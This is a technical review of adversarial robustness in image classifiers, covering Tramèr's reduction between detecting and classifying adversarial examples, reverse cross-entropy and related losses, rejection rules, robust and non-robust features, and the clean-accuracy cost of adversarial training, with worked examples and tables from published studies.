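*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly by at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

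Tramèr counts a detector as robust on an image if it accepts the original and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance $\epsilon$. Requiring it to accept the original rules out a detector that rejects everything. From any detector robust at $\epsilon$, he constructs a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on at least as many images.

Suppose a detector is robust on the truck photograph at 8/255. An attacker changes the photograph by up to 4/255, and the new classifier has to label the result:

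1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within 4/255 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

The search in step 2 can't come up empty, because the original photograph is within 4/255 of the altered image and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but the label will still be right. Writing $x$ for the original, $\hat{x}$ for the altered image and $x'$ for the one found, the triangle inequality gives

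$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The image found is therefore within 8/255 of the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance. Error-correcting codes rely on the same principle. A code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is far too slow to run in practice. With whole-number brightness values, each of the 3,072 values has up to nine settings within 4/255, so the number of images to search can have up to 2,932 digits. Tramèr uses the classifier to check claims about detectors. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 implies that a slow classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, which people can compare with the accuracy of the best known classifiers.

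The construction also works in reverse. A classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$, which rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$. If this detector accepted an attack image with a wrong label, every image within $\epsilon/2$ of it would have the same wrong label. But one of those images is the midpoint between the attack image and the original, which the robust classifier labels correctly, so the detector can't accept the attack image with a wrong label.

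### What the reduction implies for detection claims

Tramèr applied his theorem to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave error rates, he calculated a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting from 100% the classifier's ordinary error, the share of ordinary images rejected and the share of attacks missed. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which gives robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4. The theorem then implies that a classifier could achieve at least 56% at a distance of 2, where the best classifier he knew of reached 10%.

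For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the best real one. Feinman and colleagues' results imply 43% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 1.35, compared with 36% for the best classifier at the time. That is one of the smaller gaps, and progress in adversarial training since 2021 may have closed it. Tramèr thinks the claims were inflated mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector.

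Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether slow classifiers are easier to make robust than fast ones, but he points to evidence that a shortage of training data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power does. His construction needs no extra data, and it uses unlimited computing power only to classify images, not in training. He concludes that when a detector is claimed to be very robust, either it implies an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification or it was not tested hard enough.

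Provably robust methods fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, the best provably robust classifier in his comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best provably robust detector had 37% at 8/255, twice the perturbation size.

Tramèr's survey doesn't include RCE, and he couldn't have converted its AUC results anyway, because they give no useful bound on robust accuracy. The white-box test allows a rough check, since its density target corresponds to a detector that rejects about half of all ordinary images. Robust accuracy with detection therefore can't be much above 50%. If attacking any accepted image successfully took a change of at least 0.85, the average L2 norm of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10, that would imply a classifier with about 50% robust accuracy at 0.425. The adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 66% at twice that distance.

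The RCE figures aren't implausibly high. They are lower than those adversarial training later achieved without rejecting any images, although the adversarially trained classifier was newer and a less strict detector would change the RCE figures.

### Guided Complement Entropy inside PGD training

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, combined adversarial training with a loss that has a similar aim to RCE. Guided Complement Entropy (GCE) rewards a network for spreading probability evenly over the wrong classes:

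$$L_{\text{GCE}}(x, y) = \frac{p_y^{\alpha}}{\log(L-1)} \sum_{i \neq y} q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_y}$$

When the prediction is right, the sum is the negative of the non-ME score. The factor $p_y^{\alpha}$ makes the reward grow with the probability of the true class, so GCE does not need to be negated afterwards. For the truck photograph with $\alpha$ = 1/3, the loss is −0.47. Splitting the remaining probability evenly between car and ship would lower the loss to −0.89, and its minimum is −1.

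Without adversarial training, GCE helped mostly against weak attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.04, it raised accuracy under FGSM from 14.8% to 41.2%, but under PGD only from 0.0% to 5.9%. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.8%. Evening out the probabilities of the wrong classes did very little to stop strong attacks from changing the predicted label, which suggests that RCE also needs its detector.

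Chen and colleagues then put GCE into PGD training. They used it to update the weights but kept cross-entropy for the attack, on the grounds that PGD with cross-entropy had been proved optimal among attacks that use gradients. Mądry and colleagues had only conjectured something like this. The resulting accuracies under PGD were:

| Dataset | Budget | PGD training with cross-entropy | PGD training with GCE |
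|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 83.67% | 83.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 41.50% | 41.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 12.93% | 13.16% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the combination is more robust. But each test set has 10,000 images, so the gains amount to 18, 7 and 23 images. Retraining the same network from a different random start could easily produce differences of that size. The test attack also used cross-entropy throughout, and an attack designed for GCE might erase the gains. The experiment gives little reason to expect much from RCE inside PGD training, though RCE's gradients differ from GCE's, so RCE might behave differently.

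Changing the loss used in adversarial training can help, as it did in TRADES, but TRADES also changes what the attack maximises. Tramèr and colleagues warn that adding a defence to adversarial training often leaves the network less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen when the added defence makes the training attack fail, much as the attack fails in catastrophic overfitting.

### Rejection rules on adversarially trained networks

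A detector can also work alongside adversarial training. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that such a detector should try to reject only the images that the network gets wrong. An adversarially trained network labels about half of the altered images correctly, so rejecting every altered image would throw away many right answers.

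The ideal score for telling right labels from wrong ones would be the probability the network gives the true class. Suppose the network labels an image "truck" with a confidence of 0.705. The true class has a probability of 0.705 if the label is right, but might have only 0.259 if the image really shows a car. Whenever the confidence is above one half, the true class's probability is above one half if the label is right and below one half if it is wrong.

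The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so Pang, Zhang and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate the ratio of the true class's probability to the confidence. They multiply the confidence by this estimate and call the result rectified confidence. In the example, the correct ratio is 1 if the image shows a truck and 0.367 if it shows a car.

They prove that a threshold of one half on rectified confidence still separates right labels from wrong ones if the estimated ratio is off by at most $\xi/2$ and the confidence is above $1/(2-\xi)$. With $\xi$ = 0.5, the estimate may be off by at most 0.25 and the confidence must be above 0.667. The truck example meets the confidence condition, and its rectified confidence would be at least 0.53 for a truck and at most 0.44 for a car.

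The proof doesn't stop an attacker from choosing an image on which the estimate is far off. Pang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only some inputs, such as about half of the adversarial examples in one of their tests. They also note that learning an estimate that stays accurate for every perturbation within the budget amounts to training a provably robust classifier.

In their main CIFAR-10 test, they attacked PGD-trained networks using 100-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255, without accounting for the rejection rule in the attack. They set each threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly labelled images, then measured accuracy on the images that remained. AUC here measures how well a score separates correct labels from incorrect ones.

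| Score | Accuracy on accepted images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| K-density | 53.1% | 58.8 |
| Confidence | 57.3% | 76.8 |
| Rectified confidence | 58.2% | 77.6 |

For example, suppose the network labels 530 of 1,000 altered images correctly and the threshold rejects 5% of those 530. With rectified confidence, the threshold would also reject about 109 of the 470 mislabeled images and accept the other 361. With K-density, it would reject only about 26 of the 470, hardly better than rejecting images at random. K-density might be more useful on networks trained with RCE, which these were not, and the RCE paper used it to find altered images, not wrong labels.

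In the same paper, results with AutoAttack overstate the benefit of rejection. The network's accuracy under this attack was 48.6% without rejection and 84.3% with it. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so the rejection rule only had to distinguish successful attacks from unaltered images, and the attack was not optimized to evade it.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues also designed five adaptive objectives that target both the label and the rejection score, and report that their method outperformed the alternatives. In a second adaptive test, they added rectified confidence to the Carlini-Wagner loss and searched for the smallest successful change. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distance was 0.87 when the attack had to change only the label and 3.28 when it also had to evade their rejection rule. When the attack had to do both against two competing rules, the distances were 2.70 and 2.42.

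The adaptive figures probably overstate the protection, because the attack had to exceed the median score of the training images, as in the RCE test. The figure of 0.87, for an adversarially trained network without rejection, doesn't have this problem. It is about the same as the average change of 0.85 that an adaptive attack needed against RCE and K-density together. The comparison is rough, since the networks differed and the newer test used only 1,000 steps per round of binary search, which may have made its distances too large.

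## What each method changes in the learned representation

A classifier computes its logits from the final hidden vector, also called the learned representation. Adversarial training penalises the classifier when small changes to an image change its output, so the classifier learns to rely on different patterns in the image. RCE training uses only unaltered images and changes only where their hidden vectors lie.

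### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks are easy to fool because they use patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

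$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose trucks have the label +1 and cars −1, and each image has just two input values, $a$ and $b$. The value $a$ is either 1 or −1 and matches the label 80% of the time, so its agreement with the label (the average of their product) is 0.6. The value $b$ is 0.05 for every truck and −0.05 for every car, so its agreement is 1 after it is multiplied by 20 to give it variance 1. An attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.1 can lower the agreement of $a$ only to 0.5, but can reverse the sign of $b$ and lower its agreement to −1. Ordinary training favours $b$ because it predicts the label better, while adversarial training favours $a$ because the attack makes $b$ indicate the wrong class for every image.

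### A training set with mostly robust features

If this account is right, removing the non-robust features from the training images should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they picked a second image at random and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps until its final hidden vector in that network was close to the first image's. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. Features of the second image that the robust network ignores should survive, but they are unrelated to the label because the second image was picked at random.

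They trained a new network on these images with plain cross-entropy and no attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to match the hidden vectors. The budgets in the table are L2 norms. All tests used the original test images.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
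| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Matched on the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Matched on the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps or 1,000 steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss, lowered the new network's accuracy by at most two percentage points. The pattern also held when the new network had a different design, so the images did not merely encode the first network's weights. The new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. At the larger budget, its accuracy under attack was 21.85%, compared with 70.90%. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness partly to overfitting and partly to differences between the constructed images and real ones.

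### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues built a second altered dataset to test whether non-robust features are enough for classification. They picked a new class for each training image, used PGD to alter the image until an ordinary network assigned it that class, and labeled it with that class. On CIFAR-10, they limited each change to an L2 norm of 0.5, which is small enough that nearly every image looked mislabeled to a person.

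In one version, the new class was chosen at random. In the other, each class became the next one on the list, so every altered ship was labeled "truck" and every altered truck "airplane". A network that learned from the visible objects in this second version would classify an ordinary truck as an airplane. New networks trained on each set were tested for accuracy on unaltered test images with their true labels. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish.

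| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class as the label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The tiny changes that PGD makes must therefore contain information that helps to classify new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues think this also explains transferability, because networks trained separately on similar data tend to pick up the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the next-class set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

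### Objections to the features account

Random labels are initially unrelated to anything visible in the image, so a new network might learn about trucks just from a faint trace of a truck added by PGD. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked for this by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label set, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. A non-linear classifier might have found more of them. After training on the next-class set, the linear classifier reached 6.8%, which is below chance, because the robust features there point to the wrong class. The 43.7% result is therefore less open to this objection. Ilyas and colleagues designed the next-class version with this problem in mind.

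A different objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed such examples by attacking one network $f$ while penalising any effect on ten others, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, trained from different random starting weights:

$$\min_{x'}\; L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here $t$ is the target class and $y$ is the true class. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, but only 0.8% of them fooled a newly trained network in the same way. The figures for ordinary PGD were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A network trained on PGD images scored 23.7% on the true labels, while one trained on images from the new attack scored 2.5%. The second network had learned to assign the shifted labels to the visible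 objects, and did so 75.9% of the time.

Nakkiran also describes a dataset with no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after changes of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so overfitting caused the weakness.

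In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept both results. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs such as overfitting won't remove those. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which fits their explanation of transferability. Eric Wallace suggests that the new networks merely copy the first one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying its features would help on new photographs only if those features were useful.

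Non-robust features may be less useful when a network learns from images without labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) extends the comparison to this setting, called self-supervised learning. Network size also matters, since Lee and Chung found that small networks can't robustly learn many images that larger ones can. Adversarial training may therefore remove a small network's non-robust features without enabling it to use enough robust ones.

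### Input gradients

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels has one number per pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues, cited by Ilyas and colleagues, observed that these pictures tend to look more meaningful to people when the network is adversarially trained.

They offer an explanation based on a simple model. The images of two classes form clouds around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the clouds spread in each direction. The best ordinary classifier is linear and its gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Training against L2 changes leaves $\mu$ as it was but replaces $\Sigma$ with

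$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows from zero as the budget grows.

Suppose two inputs have $\mu$ = (1, 0.1) and variances 1 and 0.01. Both are equally informative, because each class centre is one standard deviation from zero in both. The ordinary gradient points along (1, 10), at 79° to the line between the class centres, so it lies mostly along the second input, which barely differs between the classes. With $\lambda$ = 10, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the gradient points along (0.84, 0.73), only 35° from that line.

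For real images, the line between the centres would be the average picture of one class minus the average picture of the other. A gradient pointing in nearly the same direction should therefore contain recognisable traces of the objects. The theorem concerns the worst-case angle for a linear classifier, so it makes the observation about deep networks plausible but does not prove it.

### Turning hidden vectors back into images

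Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared what the hidden vectors of ordinary and adversarially trained networks reveal about an image. They started from one photograph, $x_1$, and searched for a change that would give it the hidden vector of another photograph, $x_2$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\|h(x_1+\delta) - h(x_2)\big\|_2$$

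On an ordinary ResNet-50, the search found an image whose hidden vector closely matched the target's, but the image usually still looked like the starting photograph. A picture of a dog could therefore have almost the same hidden vector as a picture of a fish. On a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks, the image resembled the target, even when the target came from a class the network had never trained on or the search started from random noise.

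Visual similarity is a matter of judgement, but Engstrom and colleagues also measured how closely two images' hidden vectors could be made to match under a limit on the L2 norm of the change to the starting photograph. A small change was enough in the ordinary network, but a close match in the robust network required a change far larger than the budget used in training. The robust network's hidden vectors therefore changed more slowly than the ordinary network's, over a much wider range than the min-max objective covers.

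Researchers also searched for images that maximise a single number in the hidden vector. On the robust network, maximising the same number from different starting images consistently produced the same kind of recognisable pattern, which also appeared in the test photographs for which that number was highest. On the ordinary network, the search mostly produced patterns that people couldn't interpret.

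### Shape and texture

An attacker can erase a fine texture much more easily than an outline. If the brightness of an animal's fur varies by up to six steps around its average, a budget of 8/255 is enough to make the brightness uniform. The same budget can only reduce the contrast between a white truck cab at 230 and a dark background at 40 from 190 steps to 174. Adversarial training should therefore make a network rely more on shape and less on texture.

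Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that an ordinary network can learn to classify photographs without large shapes, using only the high-frequency component, which is the fine detail that remains after removing gradual changes in brightness. Geirhos and colleagues instead removed texture from ImageNet, which improved performance on some kinds of corrupted image. This fits the better scores of adversarially trained networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it doesn't show that those networks use shape. A direct test would use images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and count how often each network classifies by the outline.

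Adversarially trained networks still represent some texture in their hidden layers. Reiichiro Nakano found that they work well for style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. Ordinary ResNets fail at it. Style in this sense consists largely of colours and textures, so a network must represent them to transfer it.

### Transfer learning

If adversarial training produces more general features, they should be useful for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this on 12 image collections. In the fixed-feature test, they kept the ImageNet network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its hidden vectors. In the full-network test, they retrained all the weights. These are accuracies on unaltered images for six of the collections:

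| Dataset | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Full network, ordinary | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

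With fixed features, the robust networks did better on all 12 collections, by an average of 5.2 points. Without the two CIFAR collections, the average gain was 2.7 points. Retraining the whole network reduced the average gain over all 12 to 0.8 points, presumably because an ordinary network can then learn whatever features it lacks. The best robust networks were also better starting points for systems that locate and outline objects in photographs.

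Adversarially trained networks transferred better despite lower accuracy on ImageNet. One network design scored 73.66% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 56.78% after adversarial training with an L2 budget of 3. After full retraining on CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained version reached 96.08% and the adversarially trained version reached 97.27%. Among networks trained with the same budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy still transferred better. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately.

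More robustness isn't always better. Salman and colleagues chose the perturbation budget separately for each dataset, and the best values were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the others. They suspect that image resolution is part of the reason. CIFAR images are tiny and must be enlarged for an ImageNet network, which turns each original pixel into a block of pixels and increases the differences between classes. When they first shrank the images in every dataset to 32 by 32, the datasets behaved much more alike. The very large CIFAR gains are therefore a poor guide to gains on detailed photographs, where the useful features may be small enough for adversarial training to suppress.

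### The geometry of reverse cross-entropy

RCE training pushes ordinary images towards particular places in the hidden space. Suppose a network has three classes and a final hidden vector of only two numbers, $(u, v)$, and its last layer computes these logits:

$$z_{\text{truck}} = u, \qquad z_{\text{car}} = v, \qquad z_{\text{ship}} = -v$$

The network returns "truck" wherever $u$ is larger than both $v$ and $-v$. Within that region, the car and ship logits are equal only where $v = 0$, so the ideal places for trucks form a ray from the origin along the positive $u$ axis. This ray continues the boundary between car and ship. The ray for cars points in the direction (−1, 1), and the ray for ships points in the direction (−1, −1).

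A truck photograph with the hidden vector (2, 1) has logits of 2, 1 and −1 and a non-ME of 0.37. Cross-entropy training could lower its loss by increasing $u$ alone, whereas RCE training also pushes $v$ towards zero. At (2, 0), the logits are 2, 0 and 0, and non-ME reaches its maximum of 0.69.

The contours of equal non-ME run parallel to the ray, and with a threshold of 0.6 the detector accepts only trucks with $v$ between about −0.45 and 0.45. The nearest point to (2, 0) on the boundary with "car" is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. Non-ME there is 0.37, so the detector would reject it. The nearest boundary point that the detector accepts is (0.45, 0.45), at a distance of 1.61. Pang and colleagues use a similar drawing to argue that the detector forces an attacker to move the hidden vector further, though the change to the pixels may not be much larger.

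With ten classes, each image has nine wrong ones, and making their logits equal takes eight equations. If the hidden vector has 64 numbers, the ideal set generally has 64 − 8 = 56 dimensions. Only one of these changes the gaps between logits. Moving along the other 55 doesn't affect any prediction, so the RCE loss doesn't directly keep a class's hidden vectors close together in those directions, although K-density measures distance in all 64 dimensions.

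### Plots and bandwidths

To check the geometry on real images, Pang and colleagues plotted the hidden vectors of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images from ResNet-32 networks trained with each loss. They used t-SNE, which arranges points on a page so that close neighbours in the original space stay close. They report that the RCE network placed the images near low-dimensional sets, as intended.

The t-SNE plots can't show how thin those sets are. t-SNE mainly preserves neighbours, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them can be misleading, and a two-dimensional plot can't reveal the dimension of the original set. The plots also include only unaltered images, so they don't show where adversarial examples land.

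The bandwidths for K-density also suggest that the RCE network's clusters are tighter. Pang and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to 1/0.26, or 3.85, for the cross-entropy network and to 0.1/0.26, or 0.385, for the RCE network, which makes $\sigma$ about 3.2 times smaller for the RCE network. If a training image's hidden vector is at distance 1 from a new image's, it adds 0.77 to the K-density sum for the cross-entropy network but only 0.07 for the RCE network.

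A smaller bandwidth doesn't necessarily mean the clusters are tighter relative to the gaps between them. Dividing every hidden vector by 3.2 and multiplying the last layer's weights by 3.2 would leave every prediction unchanged, but the suitable bandwidth would shrink to match. A fair measure would divide the spread within classes by the distance between classes.

### Where images land and how far they move

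Engstrom and colleagues, in their reply on style transfer, measured the robustness of a layer with a ratio that is useful for comparing the two training methods:

$$R(h) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\Big[\max_{x'} \|h(x') - h(x_1)\|_2\Big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_2}\Big[\|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\Big]}$$

The ratio's numerator is the furthest an attacker can move an image's hidden vector within the budget, averaged over images. The denominator is the average distance between the hidden vectors of two different images. A low ratio means that attacks move hidden vectors only a short way compared with the usual distance between them.

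If the hidden representation in the earlier example with values $a$ and $b$ is just $20b$, all trucks land on 1 and all cars on −1. These are the tightest clusters possible, yet changing $b$ by 0.1 moves a truck to the exact centre of the cars, where its K-density would look normal. The attacker can therefore move any image by 2. With equal numbers of trucks and cars, two random images are 1 apart on average, so the ratio is 2. If the representation is $a$ instead, a change of 0.1 moves it by only 0.1 and the ratio is 0.1, even though a fifth of the images land in the wrong cluster.

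Adversarial training limits the numerator of this ratio indirectly, because a network whose hidden vectors moved freely under attack would have a high worst-case loss. The RCE loss is computed only on unaltered images and puts no limit on how far the hidden vectors can move under attack. RCE training might still change the response to attacks as a side effect, since the Carlini-Wagner attack had to alter images somewhat more to fool RCE networks, even with the detector off.

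### Tight clusters and low-rank representations

Ordinary training can produce much the same geometry as RCE. When training with cross-entropy continues long after the network has fitted all its training images, the hidden vectors of each class tend to converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. This is called neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, symmetry makes the logits of all the wrong classes equal, which is also the goal of RCE. RCE may reach this state sooner or preserve it better on new images. But neural collapse concerns unaltered training images, and ordinary networks that fit their training images almost perfectly still have a robust accuracy near zero.

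Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, tested whether confining hidden vectors to fewer dimensions makes a network robust. Even in their ordinary networks, about ten dimensions captured nearly all the variation in the final hidden vectors, which have 512 or 2,048 numbers. They added a penalty that squeezes out most of the remainder, and trained only on unaltered images. These are the accuracies of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of L-infinity PGD:

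| Network and attack | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, white-box | 31.0% | 4.5% |
| Low-rank, white-box | 78.5% | 76.6% |
| Low-rank, images made on the ordinary network | 56.8% | 20.6% |

The white-box figures for the low-rank network are almost certainly far too high. Increasing the budget from 8/255 to 20/255 barely reduced accuracy, and images transferred from another network reduced it much more than a direct attack did. Both are signs of misleading gradients. The true robust accuracy at 8/255 can't be above 56.8%, and could be much lower, since this attack left even the ordinary network with 31.0% accuracy.

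DeepFool also overstated robustness on a smaller ResNet-18. To fool the most strongly penalised network on 99% of images, it had to change them by 18% of their L2 length, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary network. But images that DeepFool made using the ordinary network fooled the low-rank one with changes of only 5.5%.

Sanyal and colleagues also built a network with a narrow layer that forces its output to have low rank, with the same rank limit in the same place as a network trained with the penalty. To reach 50% errors, attacks had to change images about twice as much for the penalised network as for either the narrow network or an ordinary one, and the narrow network sometimes did worse than the ordinary one. Low rank therefore wasn't enough to make the narrow network robust. The researchers suspect that the narrow layer blocks useful gradients early in training. Attacks also moved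 the images' hidden vectors less in the penalised network. That measurement may be too favourable if misleading gradients weakened the attacks, but it shows how the network responds to altered images, and neither low rank nor tight clusters can guarantee that this response is small.

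## What each method costs in clean accuracy

Adversarial training reduces a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, on average by about eight percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. Reverse cross-entropy (RCE) training reduces accuracy very little in the published tests, but those tests didn't include the detector, which rejects some ordinary photographs along with the altered ones.

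### Matching robust networks with ordinary ones

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean accuracy without giving the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the difference for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. For 90 models, the comparison uses the published accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design, and for another 94, that of a closely related design. Bunzel also compared every model with the best ordinary network on the Papers with Code leaderboard. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

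| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap, same or related design | Gap, same design only | Gap, best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

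The last column combines the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training with the accuracy lost to using a weaker design, so the column for identical designs is the best guide to the effect of adversarial training.

The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its match, a WideResNet-40-8. That would put the WideResNet-40-8 at 95.34%, which is exactly the accuracy Bunzel gives for it on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the similar-sized WideResNet-28-10 scored only 80.75%. The 14.0-point figure for identical designs is more reliable, although it comes from just ten models.

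Bunzel's comparison probably understates how much clean accuracy the largest CIFAR-10 networks lose to adversarial training. Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 and used the 95.34% of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8 instead. One adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16, tested with the L2 norm, scores 95.51%, so it appears to have lost nothing. An ordinary network of that size would probably score higher than both. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity group also had extra training data, which could hide part of the loss.

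A loss of this size is hard to justify by average accuracy alone. An ordinary ResNet-18 scores 93.02% on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's references. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues measured 82.92% for the same design after PGD training, and 46.74% under AutoAttack. Suppose attackers alter a share $q$ of the images and the ordinary network gets all of those wrong. Adversarial training then gives the higher average accuracy only if

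$$82.92\,(1-q) + 46.74\,q > 93.02\,(1-q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 18%. Few systems face that many attacks. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and an attacker will choose the harmful ones.

### Budget, dataset and network size

Clean accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* when they trained networks on full training sets with different budgets. In Salman and colleagues' figures, one ImageNet design loses 17 points of clean accuracy with a large L2 budget of 3.

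Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training images, most clearly on MNIST. The altered images act like extra data, and the network learns from them to ignore changes that don't matter. As the researchers added more training images, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

The dataset also makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues, who developed the fine-tuning method SAFT, measured the same networks before and after adversarial training of all their weights, with a budget of 8/255:

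| Network | Dataset | Classes | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96.26% | 85.04% | 11.2 |
| ViT-B | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 86.10% | 64.14% | 22.0 |
| ViT-B | TinyImageNet | 200 | 80.94% | 58.82% | 22.1 |
| ViT-S | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.49% | 83.09% | 11.4 |
| Swin-B | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.26% | 72.00% | 15.3 |

For ViT-B, the loss in clean accuracy was twice as large with a hundred classes as with ten. A plausible reason is that similar classes, such as two kinds of tree, differ only in details small enough for an attacker to erase.

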